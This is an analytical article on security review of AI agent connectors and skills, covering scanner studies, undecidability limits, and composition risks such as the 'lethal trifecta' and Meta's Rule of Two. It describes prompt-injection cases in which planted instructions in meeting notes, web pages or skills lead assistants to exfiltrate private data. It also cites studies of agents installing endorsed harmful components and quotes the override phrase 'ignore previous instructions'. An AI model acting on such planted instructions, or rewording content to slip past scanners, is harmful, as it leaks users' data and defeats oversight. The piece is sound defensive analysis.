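The decision was based on the test result. The assistant's administrator still has to switch off the comment tool. After that, a guest who plants an instruction will no longer be able to read the answer under the meeting's notes. Some risk remains, because the assistant could still copy a line from an email into a search, which is sent to the notes firm. The entries "not examined" and "not verified" matter as much as the findings, since a later reader would otherwise assume that somebody had checked those items.

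### A pasted address and an afternoon's work

When an employee pastes in the address of an unlisted connector, Anthropic warns that it hasn't verified the service, and the publisher may have no test account to offer. The reviewer can still connect from a dummy account, save the tool definitions and work through the same questions, although a publisher that never sought a listing has less reason to answer them. Where the publisher doesn't answer, the reviewer should record "unknown" and must base the decision on what the host system can prevent. A missing listing isn't itself a bad sign, since OpenAI tells developers to use a custom connection instead of the directory for anything private to one workspace. The harder problem is that the employee can attach the connector before a reviewer knows about it.

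Suppose a colleague at the invented company spends an afternoon with a coding agent and produces a 150-line MCP server that looks up customers' orders. The company itself is the publisher, and the tool has no privacy policy, version number or documentation. It still needs a review, even though nobody suspects the colleague of malice, because it may run with his own database password, which also allows deleting orders, and it gives the model delivery notes that customers typed.

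This case is easier than the pasted address in one respect, because the reviewer can read all the code within an hour. But the code's author may not be able to explain it. Eagle's *Prepare Plugin*, a guide for plugin developers, tells them not to submit AI-generated code if they can't explain how it works. The invented company could start its review by asking the colleague what each outside connection and database command is for. Saving the code in the company's repository gives it a version to cite in the record. The most useful result of the review would probably be a new database account that can only read orders.

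### The cost in time, and tiers by risk

Few published figures show how long reviews take. OpenAI notes in its submission rules that scans of skills can take up to two hours, but otherwise gives no estimate for its reviews. Manufact, which sells a service for preparing submissions, tells publishers to expect one to two weeks per submission. That estimate is of waiting time, and the reviewer's working time may be far shorter. Red Hat offers users a five-minute audit of a plugin's repository to run before they install the plugin. This is better than no audit, but five minutes is too short to read the code of anything except a very small plugin.

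Suppose that the invented company has 80 components and that a full review with injection tests takes 16 working hours. Reviewing them all would take 1,280 hours, or 160 working days, before anyone repeated a single review. Staff who face a queue like that will paste in addresses and not ask. The company could instead sort components into tiers:

| Tier | Typical component | Examination | Hours each | Number | Total hours |
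|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Reads public data, in an assistant with no private data | Publisher, descriptions, permissions | 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| Standard | Reads one internal system | Also data handling and ordinary test cases | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Full | Brings in outsiders' text, or can write or send, where the assistant holds private data | Also injection tests, and code where available | 16 | 5 | 80 |

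The total falls to 170 hours, or about 21 working days. These numbers are also invented. The saving depends on how many components belong in the light tier.

The platforms already sort submissions by various criteria. OpenAI holds plugins in its public directory to a higher standard than plugins installed in a single workspace, and it may require a special review if a plugin's main function needs to run on the user's computer or read arbitrary files there. Once a reviewer has checked the first version of a plugin, Anthropic can let later versions go live without a reviewer checking them. For a deploying organisation, access is the best criterion, because the organisation can establish what a tool can access without trusting the publisher. The meeting-notes connector therefore needs a full review, even though it sounds harmless, because it brings outsiders' words into an assistant that reads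 mail and gives that assistant a place to post.

The main objection to tiers is that the company has to choose one before the review, when it knows least about the component. An attacker would also try to make a component look suitable for the light tier. Sorting by access limits the damage from a wrong guess, because a component in the light tier can reach little private data. But this works only while the host system's own access stays the same. If an administrator later gives the assistant access to mail, every component that passed only the light tier's half-hour check is in the wrong tier.

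## How well automated scanners find harmful components

The light tier allows half an hour, which isn't enough to read a long skill and its scripts closely. A scanner can go through the same files in seconds, and large registries could hardly work without one. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in daily submissions on major platforms from under 50 to over 500 within weeks.

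Most large studies of these scanners cover skills, because researchers can download skills in bulk. The results apply only partly to remote connectors, whose code stays on the publisher's server.

### What each kind of scanner can see

Malware reputation services compare files and web addresses with records of earlier attacks. Google's VirusTotal, for example, collects verdicts from about seventy antivirus engines and several address-checking services. It can recognise a password-stealing program that has turned up elsewhere, but a new harmful instruction in ordinary English has no earlier record to match.

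Pattern scanners apply fixed rules to code and text without running anything. A rule might match a password written into a script, a command that downloads and runs a program, or the words "ignore previous instructions". These scanners are fast and give the same answer every time, but they can't determine what a component is for. For example, a backup tool and a program that steals data both read files and send them somewhere else.

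Other scanners have a language model read a skill's instructions and judge whether the access the skill requests fits its stated purpose. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, combines such a model with fixed rules. It can detect that a calendar skill requests access to run system commands, but it doesn't check whether a bundled program is known malware.

None of these methods runs the component, and even a test run can't reveal everything a program might do. Malware services and pattern scanners would have little to check in the invented meeting-notes connector beyond a web address and two tool descriptions. A language model might at least flag the advice to search "whenever the user mentions a customer".

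### Three scanners on one registry

ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. It scans each skill with VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a pattern scanner. A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, then receives the three results and information about the skill's origin and the registry's moderation, and classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub also produces a skill card, a short description for users. It has proposed signing skills but doesn't yet do so.

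Koc and colleagues compared the scanners' results for the latest versions of 67,453 public skills as of 31 May 2026. The percentages below are shares of the skills with each verdict.

| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Pattern scanner flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
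| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Slightly more than half of the skills in the registry (35,600) were flagged by at least one of the three scanners. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner, and only 468, or 0.69% of all skills, were flagged by all three.

The 81.9% figure overstates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged almost half the registry, far more than the other scanners did, so many of its flags could not have been matched. It accounts for 91% of the skills flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal and the pattern scanner are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills, 5,225 and 4,434. Yet they had only 586 in common, so nearly nine in ten of the skills that one flagged were not flagged by the other.

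Koc and colleagues explain that the scanners inspect different things, and the table supports this explanation. VirusTotal flagged most of the skills that received a malicious verdict, while SkillSpector flagged most of those judged suspicious. For about a quarter of the malicious verdicts, no scanner had flagged the skill, and the model relied on the skill's origin and moderation history instead.

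A model produced the verdicts using the scanners' results among its inputs, so the table can't show which scanner was right. VirusTotal's share of the malicious row may be high partly because the model relied on VirusTotal's results. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so it could make the same mistakes as the verdict model. Koc and colleagues call the verdicts a "silver standard" and warn against treating them as ground truth. People have independently confirmed some of the skills as malicious, but the first release of the data omits those labels.

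The authors all work for NVIDIA or the OpenClaw Foundation, which helps run the registry's checks. Their conclusion that a registry needs several kinds of scanner suits both employers, but they have published the data, so outsiders can check the overlaps.

One skill in the data closely resembles the invented connector. It copies a user's meeting notes to local files through the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the verdict was clean because the skill openly states what it does. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, since the score describes the access a user accepts. A company whose assistant already reads mail should check both the score and the verdict.

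### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious

Headlines about harmful skills often mix up three different findings. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that somebody could exploit, such as printing an access key into the conversation, though its author may be honest. A suspicious skill has a feature that calls for a closer look. For example, a skill that requests an access key without explaining why is suspicious until somebody finds out the reason. A malicious skill is one whose author intends harm, for example by having it secretly send them the user's access key.

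Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, used rules and language-model classifiers to scan 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills. Their definition of a vulnerability covers malicious code, careless code and risky patterns such as overly broad file access. When tested on hand-labelled skills, the scanner detected 82.5% of the vulnerable ones, and 86.7% of its findings were correct. It is therefore fairly good at finding vulnerabilities in this broad sense, but the 26.1% figure doesn't measure how many publishers are attackers.

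A month later an overlapping team returned to the same marketplaces to look for malice. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. They narrowed the field in three steps:

1. Pattern rules and a language model picked out 4,287 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network and file activity. This produced warning signs in 762 cases.
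3. Two researchers independently examined the 762 and confirmed a skill only if both judged it malicious.

Most of the other 605 were honest tools with sensitive jobs, such as credential managers and programs for testing a company's defences.

The count of 157 is a minimum because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and the team never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. The researchers rechecked 413 unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% to be missed attacks. At that rate, there would be roughly 80 missed attacks among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% of the 413 contained triggers that hadn't activated within the 60 seconds, and it is unclear how many of these candidates would have done harm.

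The earlier study also put 5.2% of skills in a class whose patterns "strongly" suggest malicious intent, more than thirty times the confirmed rate. The short test runs could explain some of the gap, but most of it is more likely due to ordinary tools often containing alarming patterns.

### Flag rates and repository context

Marketplaces publish even higher numbers. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory by March 2026. These rates don't reliably show how much more dangerous one marketplace is than another, because each used different scanners, and on Skills.sh any of three scanners could flag a skill.

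Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same two scanners on the marketplaces ClawHub and Skills.sh. Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh. A scanner based on GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% and 27.3%. Both flagged a larger share of skills on ClawHub, but the rates differed more between scanners than between marketplaces.

The rates also change over time. VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills with results in Holzbauer and colleagues' data, compared with 8.0% in Koc and colleagues' data from the end of May. The registry roughly quadrupled in size between the two counts, and the scanner or the way it reported results may also have changed.

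Many of these flags arise because scanners read a skill without the project it belongs to. A skill that opens network connections and handles keys looks alarming by itself but normal in a project for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore took 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 scanner had rated as serious, and had a model compare each skill with its surrounding code and documentation on GitHub. After this comparison, only 15 of the cases still looked suspicious.

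Those 15 cases are 0.52% of a sample of flagged skills, not of all skills, and the sample excluded ClawHub because its skills lack a surrounding GitHub project. Two people checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged them all benign, which is reassuring, but 18 is a small number. A careful attacker could also write a consistent project around a harmful skill. Still, for about one US cent per case, the check can clear false alarms before a person spends time on them.

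### How many skills are malicious

Three more research teams searched marketplaces and then had people examine the results. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, who wrote *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), work for Snyk, which makes a skill scanner. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that its developers tried on skills from seven registries. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé searched three marketplaces with their own detector.

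| Source | Skills searched | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% |

All four figures are minimums because nobody examined the skills that the detectors passed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues didn't have time to review all the flagged skills either. Their scanner found a critical-level issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%, a larger figure that is easy to mistake for a malware rate.

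Etteib and colleagues wanted a detector cheap enough to run on a whole marketplace. A small language model processes each skill, and software measures which passages receive the most attention, the weight the model gives to each part of its input. A stronger model then evaluates only the top five passages. The full search cost about $34, compared with $76 for running the stronger model on the full text of every skill.

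Two of the paper's authors reviewed 359 flagged skills. They judged 131 to be malicious, 80 to be security tools with both good and bad uses, and 27 to be false alarms, and they couldn't agree on the remaining 121. The paper's precision of 83% counts only the malicious skills and the clear false alarms, 131 / (131 + 27). The reviewers agreed that 36% of all the skills they reviewed were malicious. Two trained people with the full text disagreed on about a third of the cases, which suggests that better scanners alone won't settle what counts as harmful.

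The 131 included 82 hidden malicious skills, which posed as ordinary tools. One claimed to back up credentials securely but uploaded private keys. The hidden skills matter most to a company because an employee could install one by mistake, whereas some of the other 49 had words such as "stealer" in their titles. The 82 were about 6 in every 10,000 skills searched.

The highest counts come from ClawHavoc, a wave of malicious skills on ClawHub in early 2026. Koc and colleagues report that the security firm Koi examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious, or 12%. Koi later raised the count to 824 as the registry grew. Guo and colleagues cite a count of 1,184 by another firm, Antiy, for a coordinated campaign on ClawHub that was quite possibly ClawHavoc.

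These numbers are so much higher partly because a few publishers can upload hundreds of near-copies. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues traced 54% of the malicious skills they found to a single actor. A count made during such a campaign therefore reflects the activity of a few accounts more than the number of attackers. By the end of May, 0.3% of ClawHub's skills had an automated verdict of malicious.

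Registry-wide rates do not give the risk of the specific skill an employee picks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical-level issues in the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh, but they warn that publishers can inflate download counts and that several malicious skills had many downloads before their removal.

### A benchmark that runs the attacks

No registry has a complete list of its malicious skills, so registry data can't show how many a scanner missed. Guo and colleagues instead built a benchmark, using a language model to write malicious skills that covered 108 combinations of attack type, harmful behaviour and placement in the skill. They loaded each skill into a real coding agent inside a sandbox, logged what happened, and kept the 3,214, out of 3,757, whose intended attack they could confirm. They added the 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and 27 from the test suites of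 existing scanners. For harmless examples, they used 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills.

The confirmation is strong for malicious code, because the log records actions such as the program contacting the attacker's address. It is weaker for attacks made only of instructions, which often leave no such trace. For these attacks, a second language model judged the agent's reply, and it accepted a skill as verified even when the agent had noticed the attack and refused. For those skills, "verified" means that the attack was recognisable, not necessarily that it worked.

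These are the results for five of the twelve scanner settings that Guo and colleagues tested:

| Scanner | Main method | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
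| VirusTotal | Malware reputation | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The scanners that use a language model found most of the malicious skills, but they also flagged many harmless ones, because harmless skills also install helper programs, run commands and request keys. The other two scanners raised few false alarms but missed most of the malicious skills.

VirusTotal's 0.1% is probably too low, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that had a clean verdict.

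Results also depend heavily on which attacks are in the test. On the 703 real malicious skills alone, VirusTotal's detection rate rose from 21.6% to 87.9%. Most of these skills deliver malware, which VirusTotal is good at detecting, but it found only three of the 33 that steal credentials. A vendor that tested its scanner only on recent real attacks could report an excellent score and still miss future attacks of a different kind.

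Most scanners had more trouble with attacks made only of instructions. AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions, and Cisco's scanner fell from 96.5% to 83.1%. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest scanner, Sentry, also "collapses" on instruction-only attacks, but in the paper's results Sentry's full mode found 97.6% of them. Sentry's weakness is false alarms. Another language model wrote most of the test attacks, which may have helped the scanners that use language models.

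Etteib and colleagues report much lower detection rates for existing scanners. In a sample with 65 malicious skills, SkillSpector found 13 and Cisco's scanner found 10. But they drew that sample from skills their own methods had flagged, which favours their detector. They also describe SkillSpector as a keyword scanner, so they may have run it without its language model.

Tools built for other purposes don't reliably separate malicious skills from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues tested eleven, some designed for ordinary software packages and some for prompt injection. The ones that caught nearly all the malicious skills also flagged most of the harmless ones, and one flagged every skill in the benchmark. *MalSkills* reports confirmed malicious skills in all seven registries, some of which already ran scanners.

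### What one alarm is worth

Even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. If 30 of a registry's 10,000 skills are malicious, about the share in ClawHub's verdicts, a scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag 27 malicious skills and about 500 harmless ones.

true alarms = 30 × 0.90 = 27

false alarms = 9,970 × 0.05 ≈ 499

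share of alarms that are true = 27 / (27 + 499) ≈ 5%

Of about 526 alarms, 27 are true, so a moderator who removed every flagged skill would remove about 18 harmless ones for each malicious one. Catching all 30 malicious skills would raise the share of true alarms only from 5.1% to 5.7%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to nearly 10%.

The benchmark's rates are less reassuring. In the same assumed registry, Sentry's full mode would raise about 2,365 alarms, of which 30 would be true. Snyk's scanner would raise about 213, of which 9 would be true, and it would miss the other 21 malicious skills. A registry must either review thousands of harmless skills or let most attacks through, unless it adds a low-effort second check such as repository context.

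A small test can understate a scanner's false-alarm rate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level detectors flagged none of the 100 popular skills on Skills.sh. With a sample of 100, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05). A 3% rate would produce about 300 false alarms in the assumed registry.

A pass would also lower the chance that a skill is malicious, from 1 in 333 before the scan to 3 in about 9,474, or 1 in 3,158. This improvement depends on the assumed 90% detection rate. A scanner that finds 9% of skills that steal credentials, as VirusTotal did among the real skills in the benchmark, leaves the risk of credential theft almost unchanged.

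False alarms are easier for a deploying organisation to handle than for a registry. At the assumed rates, the invented company's 80 components would produce about four false alarms, which somebody could look into in an afternoon, and probably none of the 80 would be malicious. An alarm is a good reason to move a component to a higher review tier, but a pass is a poor reason to move it to a lower one, because the tier depends on what the component can reach and a scan doesn't change that. A pass also applies only to the version the scanner examined.

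The invented connector would probably pass all three kinds of scan, now that its publisher has narrowed the search tool's description. But the assistant obeyed a planted instruction in the company's own test, and no scan of the connector would have found that instruction because it was in a meeting note.

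## Why inspection cannot fully bound what software can do

A crane's maker publishes its rated load, the heaviest weight it may lift in a given position. If that is ten tonnes, an inspector can test the crane with slightly more and be confident that it will also hold any lighter load, because a lighter load strains the same steel less. A single test therefore covers many uses.

Nobody can give the invented meeting-notes connector a rated load. A program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that differs by a single letter. Even a search box that accepts exactly ten lowercase letters has 26<sup>10</sup>, or about 141 trillion, possible inputs, and the program behind it could do something different for just one of them. Reading the code as well as testing it helps, but a reviewer who wants a complete account of a component's capability faces four obstacles:

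- No procedure can work out how every possible program will behave.
- Much of the code runs on publishers' servers, where a reviewer can't read it.
- Written instructions have effects that depend on the model reading them.
- Components that are harmless separately can do harm together.

Only the limit on procedures has a mathematical proof behind it, and in practice it is probably the least important of the four.

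### Rice's theorem and the perfect checker

Henry Gordon Rice proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953) that no procedure can answer certain questions correctly for every program. His theorem covers every question about what a program does where the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. This includes "Does it ever send a file to a stranger?" but not "Is it longer than 100 lines?", which concerns only the program's text.

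The proof builds on a result by Alan Turing from 1936, that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. Now suppose that somebody has a perfect checker, which always determines correctly whether a component will ever send a file to a stranger. They could use it like this:

1. Take any program P, and ask whether P halts.
2. Write a component that runs P in a sealed simulation, where P can't send anything. When P has finished, the component sends a file to a stranger.
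3. Run the checker on this component.

The component sends the file if and only if P halts, so the checker's answer would also settle whether P halts. No procedure can settle that for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist.

P can be very short. It might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. A reviewer could understand every line, but to determine whether the component ever sends the file, they would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unresolved since 1742.

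Fred Cohen applied similar reasoning to malware in *Computer Viruses* (1987). Suppose that a virus detector is always right. An attacker could write a program that runs a copy of the detector on itself, spreads if the verdict is "harmless", and does nothing if the verdict is "virus". Either verdict would be wrong, so no detector can always be right. Real attackers have an easier method, which is to run a public scanner on a skill and reword the skill until it passes.

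### How much the theorem matters to a reviewer

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but a reviewer needs an answer only for the program at hand and can often get one. The 150-line server that a colleague at the invented company wrote to look up orders contains nothing like the search for unusual even numbers. Honest programmers mostly write code that other people can follow, so a reviewer can treat code that nobody can follow as a reason to refuse it.

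A reviewer can reject any software that nobody can prove safe. Linux does this with eBPF programs, small programs that users load into the core of the operating system. Before Linux loads one, a verifier tries to prove that the program will finish and will access only the memory it is allowed to use. If the verifier can't prove this, it rejects the program, even though the program may be harmless. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the verifier doesn't have to accept every harmless program. As a result, programmers must write in a restricted style.

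Rejecting code that hasn't been proven to have a property works best when the property is narrow and has an exact meaning. It suits "touches only this memory" better than "doesn't misuse customers' data", which has no exact meaning. Koc and colleagues argue that trust in a skill depends on how its stated purpose, the authority it requests and the setting in which it runs fit together, so even a perfect proof about its code would only partly settle whether to trust it.

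A third reply is that an organisation can stop a program without predicting what it will do. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider examined monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it just before a forbidden step. He showed that they can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where each violation occurs at a definite point. One of his examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It could stop the component in the proof above when it tries to send, which would require no knowledge of prime numbers.

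Such a monitor can't enforce every rule. It can't enforce "the publisher eventually deletes the recording", because the deletion might always come later. It also can't fully enforce a rule that messages must not depend on a secret, because that would require comparing the program's behavior with different secrets, and the monitor observes only one run. Banning the program from sending any messages after it reads the secret is a crude substitute that also blocks many legitimate messages.

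Undecidability therefore rules out a perfect scanner, but it is not a good reason to skip reading 150 lines of code. The scanners that ClawHub and other registries use miss harmful skills for more ordinary reasons.

### Code that only the publisher can read

Rice's hypothetical checker had the program, but a reviewer of a remote connector has only an address to which the assistant can send requests. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate from the internet-scanning company Censys of over 21,000 MCP-related endpoints worldwide in May 2026. The study confirmed about 640 active servers and ran an automated audit on 414 of them. The audit reported tool poisoning, the planting of harmful instructions in what a tool presents to the model, on 47 servers, or 11%. An outsider can look for such instructions because a server sends its tool descriptions to whoever connects.

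Good behaviour in a test doesn't prove that a server treats every user's queries the same way. Each request arrives with an account attached, so a dishonest publisher could handle the reviewer's test account properly and copy everyone else's searches.

The publisher could offer its source code for review. This would help the reviewer find careless mistakes, but the reviewer would still have to trust the publisher that the server runs that code. Specialised hardware can produce signed evidence of which program a machine has loaded, though a small notes firm is unlikely to offer it.

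Still, a remote server can harm the company only through the data it already holds, the data the assistant sends it, and the text it returns for the model to read. The company can't inspect the program, but it can limit what the assistant sends and what the assistant may do after reading the reply.

### Unchanged instructions and a new model

Instructions in English can have different effects when the model changes. A newer model may interpret "fix any problems you find" more boldly or more cautiously, because no specification defines what the sentence should make a model do. A Python script, by contrast, usually works much the same after an upgrade to Python, because the language has a specification and its maintainers test new versions against old programs.

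In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on successive versions of several models. For the main test, they built 150 pairs of skills. One skill in each pair finds something, such as a device or an access setting, and the other can change it. The agent received an ordinary task with no harmful instructions, and a run counted as harmful if the agent changed what the first skill had found. In another test, a review skill endorsed a harmful component and the agent then decided whether to install it. In a third, the agent decided on risky requests after reading advice that sounded like an authorisation but wasn't one. The table gives the share of runs that ended badly.

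| Test | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what another skill found | GPT-5.4: 4.4% | GPT-5.5: 48.1% |
| Changing what another skill found | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.0% | Claude Opus 4.6: 1.3% |
| Changing what another skill found | GLM-5: 26.4% | GLM-5.1: 25.5% |
| Installing an endorsed harmful component | Claude Opus 4.5: 100% | Claude Opus 4.6: 25.2% |
| Approving risky requests after advice | GPT-5.4: 7.3% | GPT-5.5: 17.6% |
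| Approving risky requests after advice | GLM-5: 52.9% | GLM-5.1: 17.4% |

The rates rose in some cases and fell in others, so a newer model isn't reliably safer. With five runs per pair, GPT-5.4 produced about 33 harmful runs out of 750 in the main test, and GPT-5.5 produced about 361. A company that had approved these skills while using GPT-5.4 would have had no changed files to review when it upgraded to GPT-5.5.

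The application running the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, planted an instruction on a web page telling the assistant to read a private file and email it to an attacker. They tested each model with three wordings, five times each, in five applications. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the file in 53 of 75 attempts. GPT-4.1 sent it in 9 of 15 attempts in Codex but in only 3 of 60 in the other four applications. These models are now old and the samples are small, but the GPT-4.1 result suggests that a test of a component is valid only for the model and application used in the test.

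Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, but only for as long as they offer that version. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, report experiments on a version of Claude Opus from April 2026. Anthropic has since retired that version, and the researchers had to repeat part of the work on a newer one. It is sensible to keep the injection tests from each review and rerun them whenever the model changes. This takes little effort once the tests are automated, though it will find only the problems they cover.

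### Private data, outsiders' text and a way out

The most useful account of how harmless components become harmful together comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI system:

- The system has access to private data.
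- It reads text that an attacker can influence.
- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data.

This kind of theft requires text from the attacker that contains the instruction, private data that the attacker wants, and an outward channel to deliver it. According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the outward channel. They can't do that when a user combines tools from several publishers.

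In the invented company, the three conditions come from different places:

| | Outsiders' text | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant before the connector | Incoming mail | Mail and files | None |
| Connector's search tool | Words of guests in meeting notes | Call transcripts | Search terms, which go to the notes firm |
| Connector's comment tool | None | None | Comments, which everyone who attended can read |

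The assistant met two of the conditions before anybody attached the connector, since anyone can send the company an email. Even if the meeting notes contained nothing from guests, the comment tool would meet the last condition. An attacker could put the instruction in an email and read the answer in a comment under the meeting notes. "None" in the first row may also be too optimistic. Willison points out that an image the application loads, or a link it shows the user, can carry stolen text in its address.

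Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The third ability is broader than Willison's outward channel because it also covers an agent that deletes files on an attacker's instructions without sending anything out.

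Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, and the invented company has the same options. It could restrict the assistant to text from trusted people, but that would defeat the purpose of searching calls with suppliers. It could keep mail and files out of any session that uses the connector. It could also require an employee to approve each comment, or it could refuse the comment tool, as its reviewer did. Refusing the tool stops the guest, but a dishonest publisher could still plant an instruction in one search result and read private data in the next search.

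The rule allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The agent must not be able to switch back, because text from the web may still influence the model. A monitor of the kind Schneider described could enforce this, since it only has to record whether the switch has happened.

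Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. The rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and a person may approve an action without reading the warning. An agent with no private data could still send spam for an attacker. Within its scope, however, the rule doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack, as an instruction to be careful would.

### How fast the combinations grow

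Suppose that the invented company has attached 40 of its 80 components to the same assistant. The number of possible pairs and triples is:

pairs = 40 × 39 / 2 = 780

triples = 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880

If each test took one hour, one person would need more than five working years to test every triple. Adding one more component would create 40 more pairs and 780 more triples. The results would also apply only to the current model.

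The Rule of Two avoids most of this work. A reviewer answers three yes-or-no questions about each component, 120 in all, and then checks whether all three properties occur somewhere in the set. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of components. However, the check depends on correct answers and doesn't detect other kinds of harm.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often the three properties occur in 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools. They used a language model to pick out tools that could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out, and three people checked its choices. Before testing, 5,666 tools looked risky, but the researchers confirmed only 1,062 when they ran them. These belonged to 370 servers, or 27.2% of the total. They counted 128 servers that could bring in outside text, 155 that could read private data and 96 that could send data out.

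Only two of the 1,360 servers could do all three, so a reviewer who checked each server separately for the full combination would pass nearly all of them. But if someone attaches 10 servers chosen at random with these frequencies, the chance that they have all three properties between them is about one in five. With 40 servers, it is about 92%. People don't choose at random, and an office worker who wants help with mail and web searches may well reach the full set with two or three. The census probably undercounts risky servers, because the researchers couldn't register for the outside services that about 30% of servers require.

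Zhao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit such sets. They assembled ten chains of three tools, nine of which combined tools from different servers, and planted instructions in material that the first tool would fetch. They ran the chains in the coding application Cursor, which they set to run without asking for approval. Private data reached the attacker in 36 of 100 attempts, and nine of the ten chains worked at least once. The failed chain combined a web scraper, a work planner and a catalogue of music collections. Zhao and colleagues think these tools were too unrelated for the model to connect naturally, which would mean that attackers can most easily exploit the tools that are most useful together.

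### Tests of harmless pairs

Wang and colleagues looked for risky pairs of skills in ClawHub, a real registry. They downloaded 1,520 skills and used fixed text patterns to determine which of eight abilities each had, such as reading files or sending data over the network. They listed ten combinations of abilities that they considered dangerous. More than half of the skills had a dangerous combination by themselves. The remaining 651 formed 211,575 possible pairs, and 22% of those pairs had a dangerous combination when the two skills' abilities were put together.

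Most of those matches were false alarms. Two language models and then a person examined 200 of them, and the person upheld about 18%, weighted by how common each combination was (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). From this, Wang and colleagues estimate that roughly 4% of the pairs carry a real risk, although the figure depends on an assumption about pairs that match several patterns. At these rates, 40 skills that had each passed inspection individually would produce about 174 alarms among their 780 pairs, about 32 of them real. A computer can find the 174 almost instantly, but a person would need several days to sort the real risks from the false alarms.

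A risky pair makes harm possible, but it didn't make models more willing to act in a further experiment. The researchers directly asked six models to download and run a program, and varied only the skills available. Judging by their written replies, the models complied in 17 of 18 attempts with no skills, in 12 with an unrelated pair and in 11 with a risky pair. In a separate test with three Claude models, the request came from a hidden instruction instead of the user, and none of 27 attempts succeeded. This is a much better result than in the ten chains, though the models, instructions and tools were all different.

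The paired skills that Xie and colleagues built gave more alarming results. Averaged over nine models, 33.6% of runs were harmful with both skills, compared with at most 1.4% with either skill alone. This gap is largely due to the scoring rule, which counted a run as harmful only if the agent found a target with one skill and changed it with the other. That is hardly possible with one skill. The range among models is more informative, from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

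The endorsement test is harder to dismiss. Agents installed the harmful component in about 1% of runs without an endorsement and in 84% after a review skill had endorsed it, averaged over five models. A company might attach a review skill to make its agent safer. Xie and colleagues designed the skills and ran them in a simulated environment, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens in real use.

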